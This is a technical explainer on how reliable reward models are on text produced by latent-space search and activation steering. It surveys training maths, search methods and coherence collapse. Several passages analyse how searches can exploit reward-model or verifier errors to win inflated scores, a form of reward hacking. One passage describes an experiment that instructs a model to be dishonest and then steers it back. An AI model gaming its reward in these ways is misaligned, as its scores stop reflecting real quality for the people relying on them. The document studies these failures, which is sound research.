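# How reliable are reward models on text produced by latent-space search?

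## What does a reward model learn, and what does latent-space search change?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to represent how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons between answers, then use its scores where human judgement would be too slow or expensive, either to fine-tune a language model or to choose among several answers after training. The answers in those comparisons usually come from language models that generated text one word after another. Latent-space search, a newer family of methods, instead edits the numbers inside a language model, often in whichever direction raises the reward model's score, and then turns the edited numbers back into text. The score may be a less reliable measure of quality on this text than on the text the reward model learned from.

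### From a prompt to an answer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. For the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very", *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports "quiet" as the most probable next token. To get these probabilities, the model computes a vector called a hidden state at every layer for every token position. Qwen2-0.5B, one of the small open models in the paper's experiments, has 24 layers, and each hidden state has 896 numbers. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "latent space" for the family of spaces in which these vectors lie.

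The last step leads back to words. It turns the final hidden state into one number per token in the vocabulary, 151,936 of them in Qwen2-0.5B. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with a logit of 3 for "quiet", 2 for "old" and −4 for "purple". The softmax gives "quiet" a probability of 73%, "old" 27% and "purple" 0.07%. Ordinary sampling draws one token with these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. The reference model is an unmodified copy of that model, used as the standard for what ordinary text looks like.

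### What the pairs teach

Most reward models start life as language models too. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: developers add a small linear layer that converts the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and answer into a single score $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, of which a human or AI rater preferred one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to the preference:

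$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Training minimises the average over all pairs of the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose a rater compares two continuations of the house prompt and prefers "quiet, and no light had shown there for years" to "quiet, and the house was a house". If the untrained reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training widens the gap. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability, so it falls from 0.31 at a gap of 0.8 to 0.12 at a gap of 2, and pairs that the model already orders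 correctly by a wide gap have little further influence.

Adding 100 to both scores does not change the result of this calculation. More generally, Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that any shift that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference the same, so the zero point of the score is arbitrary for each prompt. This does not affect the ranking of answers to one prompt, but it means that a rule such as "accept anything above 3" may set a different standard on every prompt.

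For searched text, the bigger issue is how the reward model scores answers that appear in no pair. The loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so an absent answer's score does not appear in it. If the reward model were a lookup table with a separate entry for each answer, the entry for "purple, and yes the very yes" could be any number without changing the loss. A neural network uses the same weights to score every answer, so fitting the pairs also determines a score for this one. That score is quite possibly sensible, but nothing in training checks it.

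In a medical example from Zhao, a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or how much brevity would have counted in another comparison. A reward model that rewards caution and one that rewards length fit this pair equally well, and they score differently only on answers that are long and careless. If the data contain few of those, the loss does little to determine which of the two models training produces.

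### Choosing among answers and changing what gets proposed

The simplest way to use a reward model at answering time is best-of-N, which draws N ordinary samples from the policy, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao et al., 2025) points out that this is unlikely to find a good answer when the policy rarely produces one. If a single draw is good with probability $p$, at least one of N draws is good with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With N = 64, that probability is 47% for $p$ = 1% but only 0.6% for $p$ = 0.01%, where an even chance would take nearly 7,000 draws.

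Best-of-N can only return texts that the policy drew, which also helps keep the score reliable. The probability that it returns any particular text is at most N times the policy's own probability of writing it. For example, a text that the policy writes once in a billion attempts comes out of best-of-64 at most about once in 16 million. Best-of-N can still pick a bad answer with an inflated score, but only one that the policy produces with some regularity.

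Latent-space search removes that cap. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, state the objective in a form that *GradCuit* (2026), a later method, takes as representative:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h} \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h,\,x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

As before, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $r$ the score. The policy is $\pi$, and $h$ is a set of hidden states that the search may alter. The search looks for hidden states whose decoded text scores well. Other methods alter the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) or the logits, and "latent-space search" covers all of these methods as long as they produce text.

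Suppose the search adds a vector to the final hidden state on the house prompt, and this raises the logit of "purple" by 8, from −4 to 4. The word's probability rises from 0.07%, or about one in 1,500 samples, to 67%. The policy then continues from "The house at the end of the street was very purple" as it would from any other text. The method of Li and colleagues works in roughly this way. It edits the states behind an opening fraction of the answer, such as the first 20%, and leaves the rest to normal generation. Much of a searched answer can therefore be the policy's usual prose, written after an opening that ordinary sampling would hardly ever have produced.

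Latent-space search and best-of-N differ in degree. A weak edit may return the same text the policy would have written anyway, and best-of-N with an enormous N will reach some rare text. But latent-space search can reach rare text with little compute, and the score can steer it there.

### Strange states, strange text and wrong scores

An unusual hidden state, unusual text, and text that the reward model scores wrongly can each occur without the others, but discussions often fail to distinguish them.

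Latent-space search almost unavoidably produces unusual hidden states. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Steering makes the same kind of edit as latent-space search, though it does not search for reward. They proved, under mild assumptions about how the model's weights are initialised, that a steered state matches the state produced by any prompt with probability zero. Prompts are countable, so the states they produce are only countably many points in a continuous space, and a push in a generic direction almost surely misses them all. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it holds for a tiny change as well as a large one, and it does not by itself show that steered states are far from natural ones. Their experiments give better evidence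 on that question. On three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, they ran an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states token by token. It recovered the prompts behind natural states but failed at the first token on steered states, for every model and prompt tested. Yet the sample outputs from the steered models are readable English.

Changing a hidden state may not change the text. Janiak and colleagues compared two prompts, "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". They replaced one prompt's hidden state after the first layer with a series of mixtures of the two prompts' states. The model's output hardly changed near either end of the series but changed sharply in between. They call the ranges where the output hardly changes stable regions, and found similar behaviour in several model families, though not in Gemma. Inside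 a stable region, an edited state gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as the unedited one, and often the same words.

A reward model can score unusual text correctly and ordinary text incorrectly. It may handle "very purple" perfectly well, though that is an odd thing to write about a house. Li and colleagues found that their method often reached the correct answer to a mathematics problem through reasoning that people could not follow. A checker that compares only the final answer scores such text correctly. Zhao's standard example of a wrong score on ordinary text is length. If raters tended to prefer detailed answers, a reward model may give a high score to padding written in fluent, familiar prose.

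A standard reward model takes only the text of the prompt and answer as input, so it gives the same answer the same score regardless of which hidden states in the policy produced it. An unusual hidden state can cause a scoring error only through the text it produces. Evidence that search drives hidden states into unusual regions therefore does not by itself show that the output's scores are wrong.

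*Latent Reward Steering* (2026) is an exception because its reward model scores an encoded version of the hidden state directly, before any text exists. The method then changes that encoding to raise the score, so an unusual state can earn a falsely high score without first producing unusual text. The method of Yuan and colleagues is a partial exception. It computes the score on the single most probable token at each position, which is real text, but it computes the gradient that directs the next edit as though each position held a blend of many tokens.

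### Why "outside the data" is a matter of degree

Searched text is always within the support of the policy, meaning that the policy could have written it, because the softmax gives every token, and therefore every string of tokens, a probability above zero. As Zhao notes, the probability of a sequence can still be astronomically small. A 40-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 is unremarkable prose, yet its total probability is about one in a trillion. If each token has probability 0.01, the total is $10^{-80}$. Since even ordinary answers have tiny probabilities, it is more useful to measure how surprising a text is compared with ordinary answers to the same prompt. The usual measure is surprisal, which is minus the log probability that the reference model gives the text. It is 28 nats for the first answer and 184 for the second.

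Even this measures distance from the policy rather than from the reward model's training data. Text is off-distribution when it is so rare among the answers in that training data that its score is an extrapolation. Those answers often come from models other than the policy. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on answers from 17 language models. A phrase that the policy would almost never use may be common in such a collection, and some patterns common in the policy's text may be missing from it.

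Their experiment also shows that a reward model can lose accuracy simply because the answers come from models it wasn't trained on. It used a stronger "gold" reward model as the standard of truth and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two scorers rank answers identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. On new prompts, one reward model reached a τ of 0.705 against the gold scorer when the answers came from the 17 models used in training. On the same prompts with answers from four other models, τ fell to 0.587. Ignoring ties, the two scorers ordered about 15% of pairs differently for the training models and 21% for the new ones. All of these answers were ordinary samples, produced without editing hidden states or optimizing for a high score.

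This is indirect evidence about latent-space search. τ can fall because the reward model scores unfamiliar answers badly, or because the new answers are closer together in quality and so harder for any scorer to rank. The same ambiguity arises when measuring how reliable reward models are on text from latent-space search.

### The question, stated precisely

Zhao defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between its error on the distribution that supplied the training comparisons and its error on the answers of a policy optimised against it. For latent-space search, the more useful question is whether the score is less accurate on searched candidates than on ordinary samples of equal true quality from the same policy on the same prompts. Ordinary samples are the natural baseline because a developer would otherwise use them. True quality is whatever the score is meant to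 measure, such as correctness or careful human judgement.

Holding answer quality constant matters because search changes the proportion of answers that are correct. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, wherever they come from. If half of the ordinary samples are correct, then 86% of the high-scoring ones are correct. If only a fifth of the search's answers are correct, that figure drops to 60%, even though the reward model still gives high scores to correct and wrong answers at the same rates. Users have good reason to care about the drop, but it happens because the search proposes fewer correct answers, and a better search would fix it.

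The score can go wrong in two ways. First, it may be inflated, giving a searched answer more points than an ordinary answer of the same quality. Uniform inflation doesn't affect the ranking if every candidate comes from the search, but it gives searched answers an unfair advantage when they compete with ordinary ones. Second, the ordering may fail, so that better searched answers no longer tend to score higher and the score doesn't help choose even among them. Li and colleagues cite a version of this concern as a reason to edit only part of an answer, since heavy changes can make the reward unreliable, especially when the decoded text stops making sense. Testing for either fault requires searched and ordinary answers to the same prompts, and a measure of quality that does not come from the reward model that guided the search.

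## How do latent-space methods produce their candidates?

Latent-space search methods repeatedly change some vectors or logits inside the policy, turn the result into text, and score it with a verifier (any scorer of answers). They differ in which vectors or logits they change, how much information from the verifier goes into each change, and which verifier they use. Three of the seven methods below, LatentSeek, GradCuit and Soft Reasoning, prompt the policy to judge its own answers and use no trained reward model in their main experiments, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

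### Stepping away from a rejected answer

LatentSeek, the method of Li and colleagues, edits the final hidden states, which the policy's last step turns into logits. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes a step-by-step answer in the ordinary way, and the search stores the final hidden state behind each token.
2. The search keeps the first fraction ρ of these vectors and drops the rest.
3. The verifier gives the whole answer a score between −1 and 0. If the score passes a threshold, the search stops and returns the answer.
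4. Otherwise the search updates the kept vectors and converts each one into its most probable token. The policy continues from this opening to the end of a new answer, and the search returns to step 3, typically for at most ten updates.

The verifier's prompts cover four checks: whether the final answer is right, the calculations are correct, the solution addresses the problem, and the solution reaches a definite conclusion.

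Choosing a token is a jump, so the score has no useful derivative with respect to the vectors. LatentSeek gets around this with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method that needs only the value of the score. Write $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the kept vectors and $T$ for the length of the answer. The probability of an answer is then

$$\pi(y \mid z, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \pi(y_t \mid z_t) \prod_{t=N+1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

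The search tries to raise the expected score, $J(z) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of $J$ is the expected value of $r \, \nabla \log \pi$. Only the first product contains the vectors, and each factor in it contains just one of them, so

$$[\nabla J]_t = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_{z_t} \log \pi(y_t \mid z_t)\big], \qquad z \leftarrow z + \eta \nabla J(z),$$

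where $\eta$ is the step size. In practice a single decoded answer stands in for the expectation.

Since the scores never exceed zero, every update makes the current tokens less probable. Suppose the policy has written "quiet" after the house prompt and the verifier returns −1. At the earlier probability of 73% for "quiet", the gradient lowers its logit by 0.27, raises that of "old" by 0.27, and raises that of "purple" by less than 0.001, before scaling by the step size. The update therefore favours the policy's second choice, whatever was wrong with the answer. Because the update changes the hidden state, it also raises the logits of other tokens whose output weights resemble those of "old", which may be how stray fragments get in. Li and colleagues avoid positive scores because these would make the current tokens more probable, and taking the most probable token at each position would then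 return the same text.

The size of the score matters less than the formula suggests. The official implementation, which *GradCuit* used for its comparisons, applies the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so the first update is equally large whether the score is −0.3 or −1. Much of the verifier's influence therefore comes from determining when the search stops. When Li and colleagues replaced the score with a constant −1, accuracy fell by 14 points on average. A constant −1 never meets the stopping threshold, so the search kept editing answers that were already right. This may explain some of the drop, which Li and colleagues read as evidence that the score guides the search well.

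### How neighbouring tokens stop fitting together

In ordinary generation, the hidden state behind each token depends on the tokens before it. If the policy writes "Los", the next state makes "Angeles" likely. LatentSeek treats the states in the edited opening as independent, so changing one doesn't recompute the next. If an update turns "Los" into "New", the next state still decodes to "Angeles" because it was computed with "Los" before it. Ordinary generation would have recomputed that state and probably written "York". The update can't correct the mismatch directly because the gradient for each state involves only the token at its own position.

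*GradCuit* gives an example in which the original answer describes an integer "such that" it meets some condition, while LatentSeek's version has "that that". Most likely, one vector moved from "such" to "that" while the next one didn't change. After the opening, the policy returns to generating one token at a time, conditioned on the damaged opening.

Li and colleagues deliberately made each vector independent of the earlier tokens. Otherwise, they argue, the first vector would control everything after it and the search would concentrate on that position. They also compare their method to multi-prover interactive proofs, a setting in complexity theory where several provers who cannot communicate try to convince a verifier. Each edited token acts as a prover, and the policy's continuation and the reward together act as the verifier. Limiting each prover to a single token does not shrink the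 class of problems such a system can decide, because the verifier can require the provers' answers to be consistent. Li and colleagues present this only as a heuristic, since it ignores whether gradient updates can reach the right tokens. It also requires a strong policy and a well-aligned reward model. The requirement on the reward model is a large assumption here, because it presupposes that the score is reliable on text whose pieces may not fit together.

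GradCuit keeps the policy's normal way of writing. It appends a fixed sentence to the prompt, inviting the policy to think the problem through step by step, and runs the text through the first half of the network's layers. The search then adjusts the vectors for that sentence, while later layers let every token of the answer attend to them. The policy still sees each word before it chooses the next, so a changed word changes what follows. With $z_i$ now standing for one of these middle-layer vectors, the gradient adds up contributions from the whole answer:

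$$\nabla_{z_i} J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_{z_i} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z, x)\big].$$

The verifier gives an answer a score of 0 if it accepts it and −1 if it rejects it. A score of 0 ends the search, so every gradient the search uses has $r = -1$. Each update therefore lowers the probability of the rejected answer as a whole, and the only information it uses from the verifier is that the answer was rejected. *GradCuit* also tested random directions in place of the gradient, and these were slightly more accurate on average than LatentSeek's score-guided updates (60.6% against 60.3%). Each random step had length 0.001, so ten steps could move the vectors by at most 0.01. Presumably most of the benefit came from retrying until the verifier accepted an answer.

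The verifier in GradCuit receives only the question and the extracted final answer, so odd wording in the reasoning can affect its verdict only by changing that answer. LatentSeek's verifier receives the whole text, including any damaged opening.

### Learning from scores across several attempts

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Reasoning*, restrict the search to a single vector, the embedding of the answer's first token. The policy first picks its most probable opening token, with embedding $z$. The search then creates variants

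$$z_i' = z + \sigma \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the disturbance, and puts each one in the place of the first token. From there the policy always takes the most probable next token, so each vector leads to exactly one answer.

The objective has two parts. For the first, the policy reads a batch of candidate answers and writes a refined answer, and each candidate earns 1 if it agrees with the refined answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the whole batch shares a mistake, the refined answer may well repeat it. The second part is the sum of the log probabilities of the candidate's tokens, which is meant to keep the text coherent. As printed, this sum is not divided by the length of the answer, and it can easily outweigh the first part. An answer of 200 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.9 gets about −21, while one of 150 tokens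 gets about −16. Unless the implementation rescales the two parts, a wrong answer can outscore a correct one by being shorter.

The search has no gradient of this objective. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the vectors tried so far and their scores, then predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for any untried vector. If $f^*$ is the best score yet and $\Delta = \mu - f^*$, the expected improvement is

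$$\text{EI} = \Delta\, \Phi(\Delta/s) + s\, \phi(\Delta/s),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. The next vector to try is the one with the highest expected improvement. A vector with a predicted score 1 below the best and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.004. Another that should fall 2 below, but with a standard deviation of 4, has 0.79 and gets tried first. So the search has a taste for regions where it knows little, at least early on.

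Bayesian optimisation works badly beyond 20 or 30 dimensions, and embeddings have hundreds or thousands. Zhu and colleagues therefore search a space with far fewer dimensions and map each point into the embedding space with a random matrix. This restricts the search to part of the embedding space, but the embeddings it reaches may still be unusual.

### Climbing a learned value function

Another family of methods trains a small network to predict the eventual reward from a hidden state, and then edits hidden states in the direction that raises the prediction. Kong and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as RE-Control. At each token, RE-Control adds a control vector $u_t$ to the policy's state. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) writes the edit at the final hidden state $z_t$ as

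$$y_t \sim \operatorname{softmax}\big(W(z_t + u_t) + b\big),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the policy's output layer.

*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) describes how the value function $V$ is trained. The policy generates answers, and a reward model scores each finished answer. Training minimises the squared error between $V$'s prediction at each token and a target. At the last token, the target is the reward model's score. At every earlier token, it is $V$'s own value for the next state, so information about the final score spreads backwards through the answer. Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts to collect the states and rewards.

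When the policy answers a new prompt, the search takes repeated steps up the gradient of $V$ before choosing each token:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + a\, \nabla V(s_t + u_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the unedited state and $a$ the step size. In their own experiments Ashrafi and colleagues took 100 steps per token with a step size of 0.5 or 1. The policy then reads the chosen token before it computes the next state, so neighbouring tokens don't drift apart as they can in LatentSeek.

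The reward model's only role was to score the training answers. After that, $V$ works on hidden states alone, and no verifier reads the finished text. $V$ learned from states that the unmodified policy produced, but the edits create states that almost certainly match no prompt. $V$ must therefore extrapolate, and if it overrates an edited state, the policy can choose a worse next token. Ashrafi and colleagues found signs of this. When they used larger steps, or more of them, than in their chosen settings, the average reward fell, as measured by the same reward model that had scored the training answers.

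Their own method, Pref-CTRL, keeps RE-Control's search and changes the training of $V$. It adds two terms to the loss, using pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other:

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(s^{\text{pref}}) - V(s^{\text{rej}})\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \big(V(s^{\text{gen}}) - V(s^{\text{pref}})\big)^2.$$

Here $s^{\text{pref}}$, $s^{\text{rej}}$ and $s^{\text{gen}}$ are the final states of the preferred answer, the rejected answer and an answer from the policy. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss from reward-model training, applied to hidden states. The second keeps the value of the policy's answer close to that of the preferred one, which Ashrafi and colleagues intend as protection against overoptimisation. This second term affects $V$ during training but does not limit how far the search may later move a state.

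Two related methods edit the same vectors without a value function. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* tries random edits and weights them by the rewards of the answers they produce. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) optimises a whole sequence of edits to increase the reward of the finished answer, while penalising changes to the policy's output distribution.

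### Following the reward model's own gradient

Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), a method by Yuan and colleagues, uses the reward model's gradient directly to guide its search. This gradient shows how the score would respond to small changes in the input. SEA starts from the logits of an ordinary answer and revises them at all positions at once, usually in four parallel runs.

SEA aims at the distribution that gives the best trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

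$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\alpha r(x,y)}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Yuan and colleagues' hyperparameters correspond to $\alpha = 10$. At that value, one extra point of reward offsets a text being about 22,000 times less probable under the reference model.

Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi^* = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \alpha r - \log Z$, and $Z$ does not depend on the answer. Langevin dynamics, a standard way to sample from a distribution with the help of its gradient, moves uphill on $\log \pi^*$ and adds noise. Writing $\ell$ for the logits, the step is

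$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + \eta\, \nabla_\ell \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \alpha r(x,y)\big] + \sqrt{2\eta}\; \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The SEA paper defines an energy $E = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \alpha r$, which is high for good answers, but its printed update has a minus sign in front of the gradient. Taken literally, this update would move the logits toward improbable answers with low rewards. Rewards rise in the reported runs, so the code presumably has the right sign. SEA also uses Adam, adds noise whose printed variance is fixed regardless of the step size, and stops long before a Langevin sampler would normally converge, so it is safer to regard it as noisy hill-climbing than as sampling from $\pi^*$.

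SEA uses a straight-through estimator to pass the gradient from tokens back to logits. It computes the score from real tokens and the gradient from a blend of tokens weighted by their softmax probabilities $p_j$. Let $g_j$ be the reward model's gradient for token $j$, and let $\bar g$ be the average of these gradients under the same probabilities. At a softmax temperature of 1, the gradient with respect to the logit of token $j$ is $p_j(g_j - \bar g)$.

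If the reward gradient in the house prompt example is 0 for "quiet", 0.5 for "old" and 2 for "purple", the pushes on their logits are about −0.10, +0.10 and +0.001. "Purple" has the largest reward gradient but gets only a small push because its probability is low. Adam removes most of this effect because it rescales each logit's gradient separately. On the first step, ignoring the reference model's term, "purple" would gain about as much as "old". SEA partly restores the effect with a mask that favours tokens with higher probability under the reference model.

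The figure of 2 is only an estimate, made while "quiet" was still in the sentence. It describes how the score would change if the input moved slightly towards "purple", but replacing the word is a large jump. If the token changes, the next step computes the real score of the new text, so SEA can recover from a bad estimate, provided the reward model scores the new text correctly.

Editing all positions together could break the fit between neighbouring positions, as in LatentSeek. The term $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ counters this by lowering the objective for unlikely sequences, though with $\alpha = 10$ a modest gain in reward can outweigh this penalty. After the last step, SEA decodes the logits into text and has the policy revise it, so the user may receive a rewrite of the answer the search optimised.

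Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, use the same kind of gradient but keep much less of what it produces. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(y) = -\lambda r(x,y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ plays the part of $\alpha$. Going downhill on $\mathcal{L}$ is the same as going uphill on SEA's objective, with the signs right. They also prove that adding Langevin noise to this descent yields samples from the ideal policy, on the assumption that the language model extends smoothly from tokens to the continuous space between them.

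The method first has the policy generate a full answer, then improves all of the answer's logits by gradient descent. It takes only the first token from the result and discards the rest. If that token is the same as before, the method accepts it and moves on to the next position. If it differs, the unmodified policy generates a new continuation after it, and the method keeps the new token only if the reward model scores the new answer higher than the old one. The method also skips positions where the policy is already confident, so it intervenes mostly where the policy had several plausible options.

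Finally, the reward model compares texts that the policy wrote in the ordinary way, apart from the occasional substituted token. This step rejected 29–40% of the proposals, compared with about 66% of ordinary samples under best-of-8, so the gradient does find tokens that lead to higher scores. But the same reward model selects which proposals to keep, so these figures don't show that the answers are better.

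Both methods require the reward model and the policy to share a vocabulary, because a gradient over one model's tokens cannot be applied to a model that splits text differently.

### How exposed each method is to the verifier's errors

A verifier's mistakes can do more harm when its scores can steer the search toward them. At one extreme, Li and colleagues tested a baseline that adds Gaussian noise to the hidden states once, with a variance between 0.5 and 1, and decodes the result. Because no score guides the noise, it has no tendency to produce answers that the verifier overrates. It may still produce strange text, and its accuracy was slightly below that of the unedited policy.

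Methods that receive only scores can run into a verifier error simply by trying many answers. GradCuit examines up to eleven answers to a question, counting the first. Suppose the policy never solves the problem and the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of its answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in eleven is $1 - 0.9^{11}$, or 69%. Drawing the same number of ordinary samples, and stopping when the verifier accepts one, carries the same risk, so this part of the risk has little to do with latent space. Soft Reasoning can do somewhat worse, because it uses earlier scores to guide its search and may concentrate on a region where the verifier scores answers too highly.

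A gradient gives the search far more information. For a 100-token answer and a vocabulary of 151,936, a reward model's gradient contains about 15 million numbers per step, each an estimate of how replacing one token would change the score. If the reward model overrates an odd phrase, the gradient may steer the search towards it. In RE-Control and Pref-CTRL, the reward model's errors reach the search indirectly, through a small network that has learned to approximate the reward model's scores.

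The ranking below is based on how the methods work, and no experiment has confirmed it using the same policy and verifier for every method. The relative order of value gradients and reward-model gradients is the least certain part, because a value function makes its own errors on edited states. Ranking ∇-Reasoner by its gradient may also place it too high, because it discards most of the optimised text.

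| Exposure | Method | What the search changes | What guides the change | What the verifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: unguided noise | Gaussian noise | Final hidden states, once | Nothing | Nothing |
| Low: score-only feedback | GradCuit | Vectors inserted at a middle layer | Rejection of the current answer | The question and the final answer |
| Low: score-only feedback | LatentSeek | Final hidden states behind the opening | A score between −1 and 0 | The whole answer |
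| Low: score-only feedback | Soft Reasoning | The first token's embedding | A statistical model of earlier scores | A batch of answers |
| High: learned value gradient | RE-Control, Pref-CTRL | The hidden state at each token | The gradient of a value function | Hidden states, with no check of the text |
| Highest: reward-model gradient | ∇-Reasoner | Logits, keeping one token at a time | The reward gradient and the reference model's log probability | Full answers that the policy continued normally |
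| Highest: reward-model gradient | SEA | Logits at every position | The reward gradient and the reference model's log probability | The most probable token at each position |

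## When does guided text lose its coherence, and why can fluency checks miss it?

A strong enough edit to the policy's hidden states makes the text that follows stop making sense. The text may repeat itself, wander from the question or lose its grammar. This coherence collapse matters for scoring because a reward model has probably learned from little text of this kind. Most measurements of it come from activation steering and related forms of guidance that involve no reward model, so they apply to latent-space search only by analogy.

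### Why a large edit breaks the text

When a search edits a hidden state halfway up the network, the layers above turn the edited state into next-token probabilities. During training, those layers only received states that the lower layers had computed from real text, so training did not determine how they should process other states. A small edit usually does little harm, as the stable regions found by Janiak and colleagues suggest, but a large one can produce a state that the upper layers process badly.

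Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into a formula. They suppose that the hidden states of text the model handles well lie on or near a manifold, which here means a low-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible states. Steering moves a state $h$ along a straight line to $h + m\,\Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the steering direction and $m$ the strength. Far enough along, the line leaves the surface. A quantity called validity, between 0 and 1, describes how reliably the later layers can still decode the state:

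$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

$m_0$ is the strength at which the line meets the manifold, $L$ sets how far the state can move before validity drops much, and $p$ sets how fast validity drops after that. All three have separate values for positive and negative strengths.

Validity then enters two other quantities. Preference is the model's leaning towards the target concept, such as a favourable restaurant review over an unfavourable one. Utility is its ability to produce a valid review at all. In log-odds, the model is

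$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta_u D(m) + b_u,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how well the steering direction lines up with the concept, and the remaining letters are constants. Take $m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$, $p = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 1$, with $\beta$ and $b$ zero. Raising the strength from 1 to 2 lifts preference from 0.89 to 1.41, while validity falls from 0.89 to 0.71. Raising it from 4 to 8 lifts preference only from 1.79 to 1.94, but validity falls from 0.45 to 0.24. At high strengths, pushing harder gains almost nothing on the target and still damages the text.

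Xu and colleagues assume that the manifold exists, that validity falls as steering gets stronger, and that this fall is the main cause of lost utility. They chose the formula for $D$ because it is smooth and convenient. They measured how the two log-odds change with steering strength in two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Preference rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and declined on both sides. The formula fits these curves well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 for utility in every setting and between 0.83 and 0.99 for preference.

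That supports the manifold less than it seems to, because the utility curve has up to eight adjustable numbers, which make a smooth hump fairly easy to fit. The distance to the manifold appears only as one of the fitted numbers, so any other kind of damage that grew smoothly with strength would probably fit about as well. The utility measure is also narrower than coherence. Xu and colleagues compute it from the combined probability of two prepared answers, one on each side of the concept, so a coherent third answer would not count towards it. The measurements do support the trade-off itself, whatever its cause.

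The manifold explanation fits GradCuit, which edits a middle layer, better than it fits LatentSeek, SEA or ∇-Reasoner. Those three edit final hidden states or logits, so there are no later layers at the edited position that could process the altered state incorrectly. Incoherence in their output more likely comes from neighbouring tokens that don't fit together.

### What happens as the push gets stronger

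In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, to be dishonest or dismissive, and then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. Their uniform method adds the same vector at every token. Two selective methods skip tokens whose hidden state is already on the good side of a boundary between good and bad behaviour.

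As steering strength increased, uniform steering moved hidden states further from their original positions, while the selective methods shifted them by a fairly constant amount. Uniform steering towards compassion also lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. The experiment cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so in many cases the model had probably lost the ability to stop.

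Herbster and colleagues tested how natural the text was by calculating its cross-entropy, the average surprisal per token, under the unsteered model. Cross-entropy rose at high strengths of uniform honesty steering, as expected if the text was becoming strange. In the other settings on this model, it was lowest near the strength that worked best. That minimum may reflect a change in content rather than good fluency, because the unsteered model scored the text with instructions to behave well, and under such instructions an honest answer has lower surprisal than a dishonest one.

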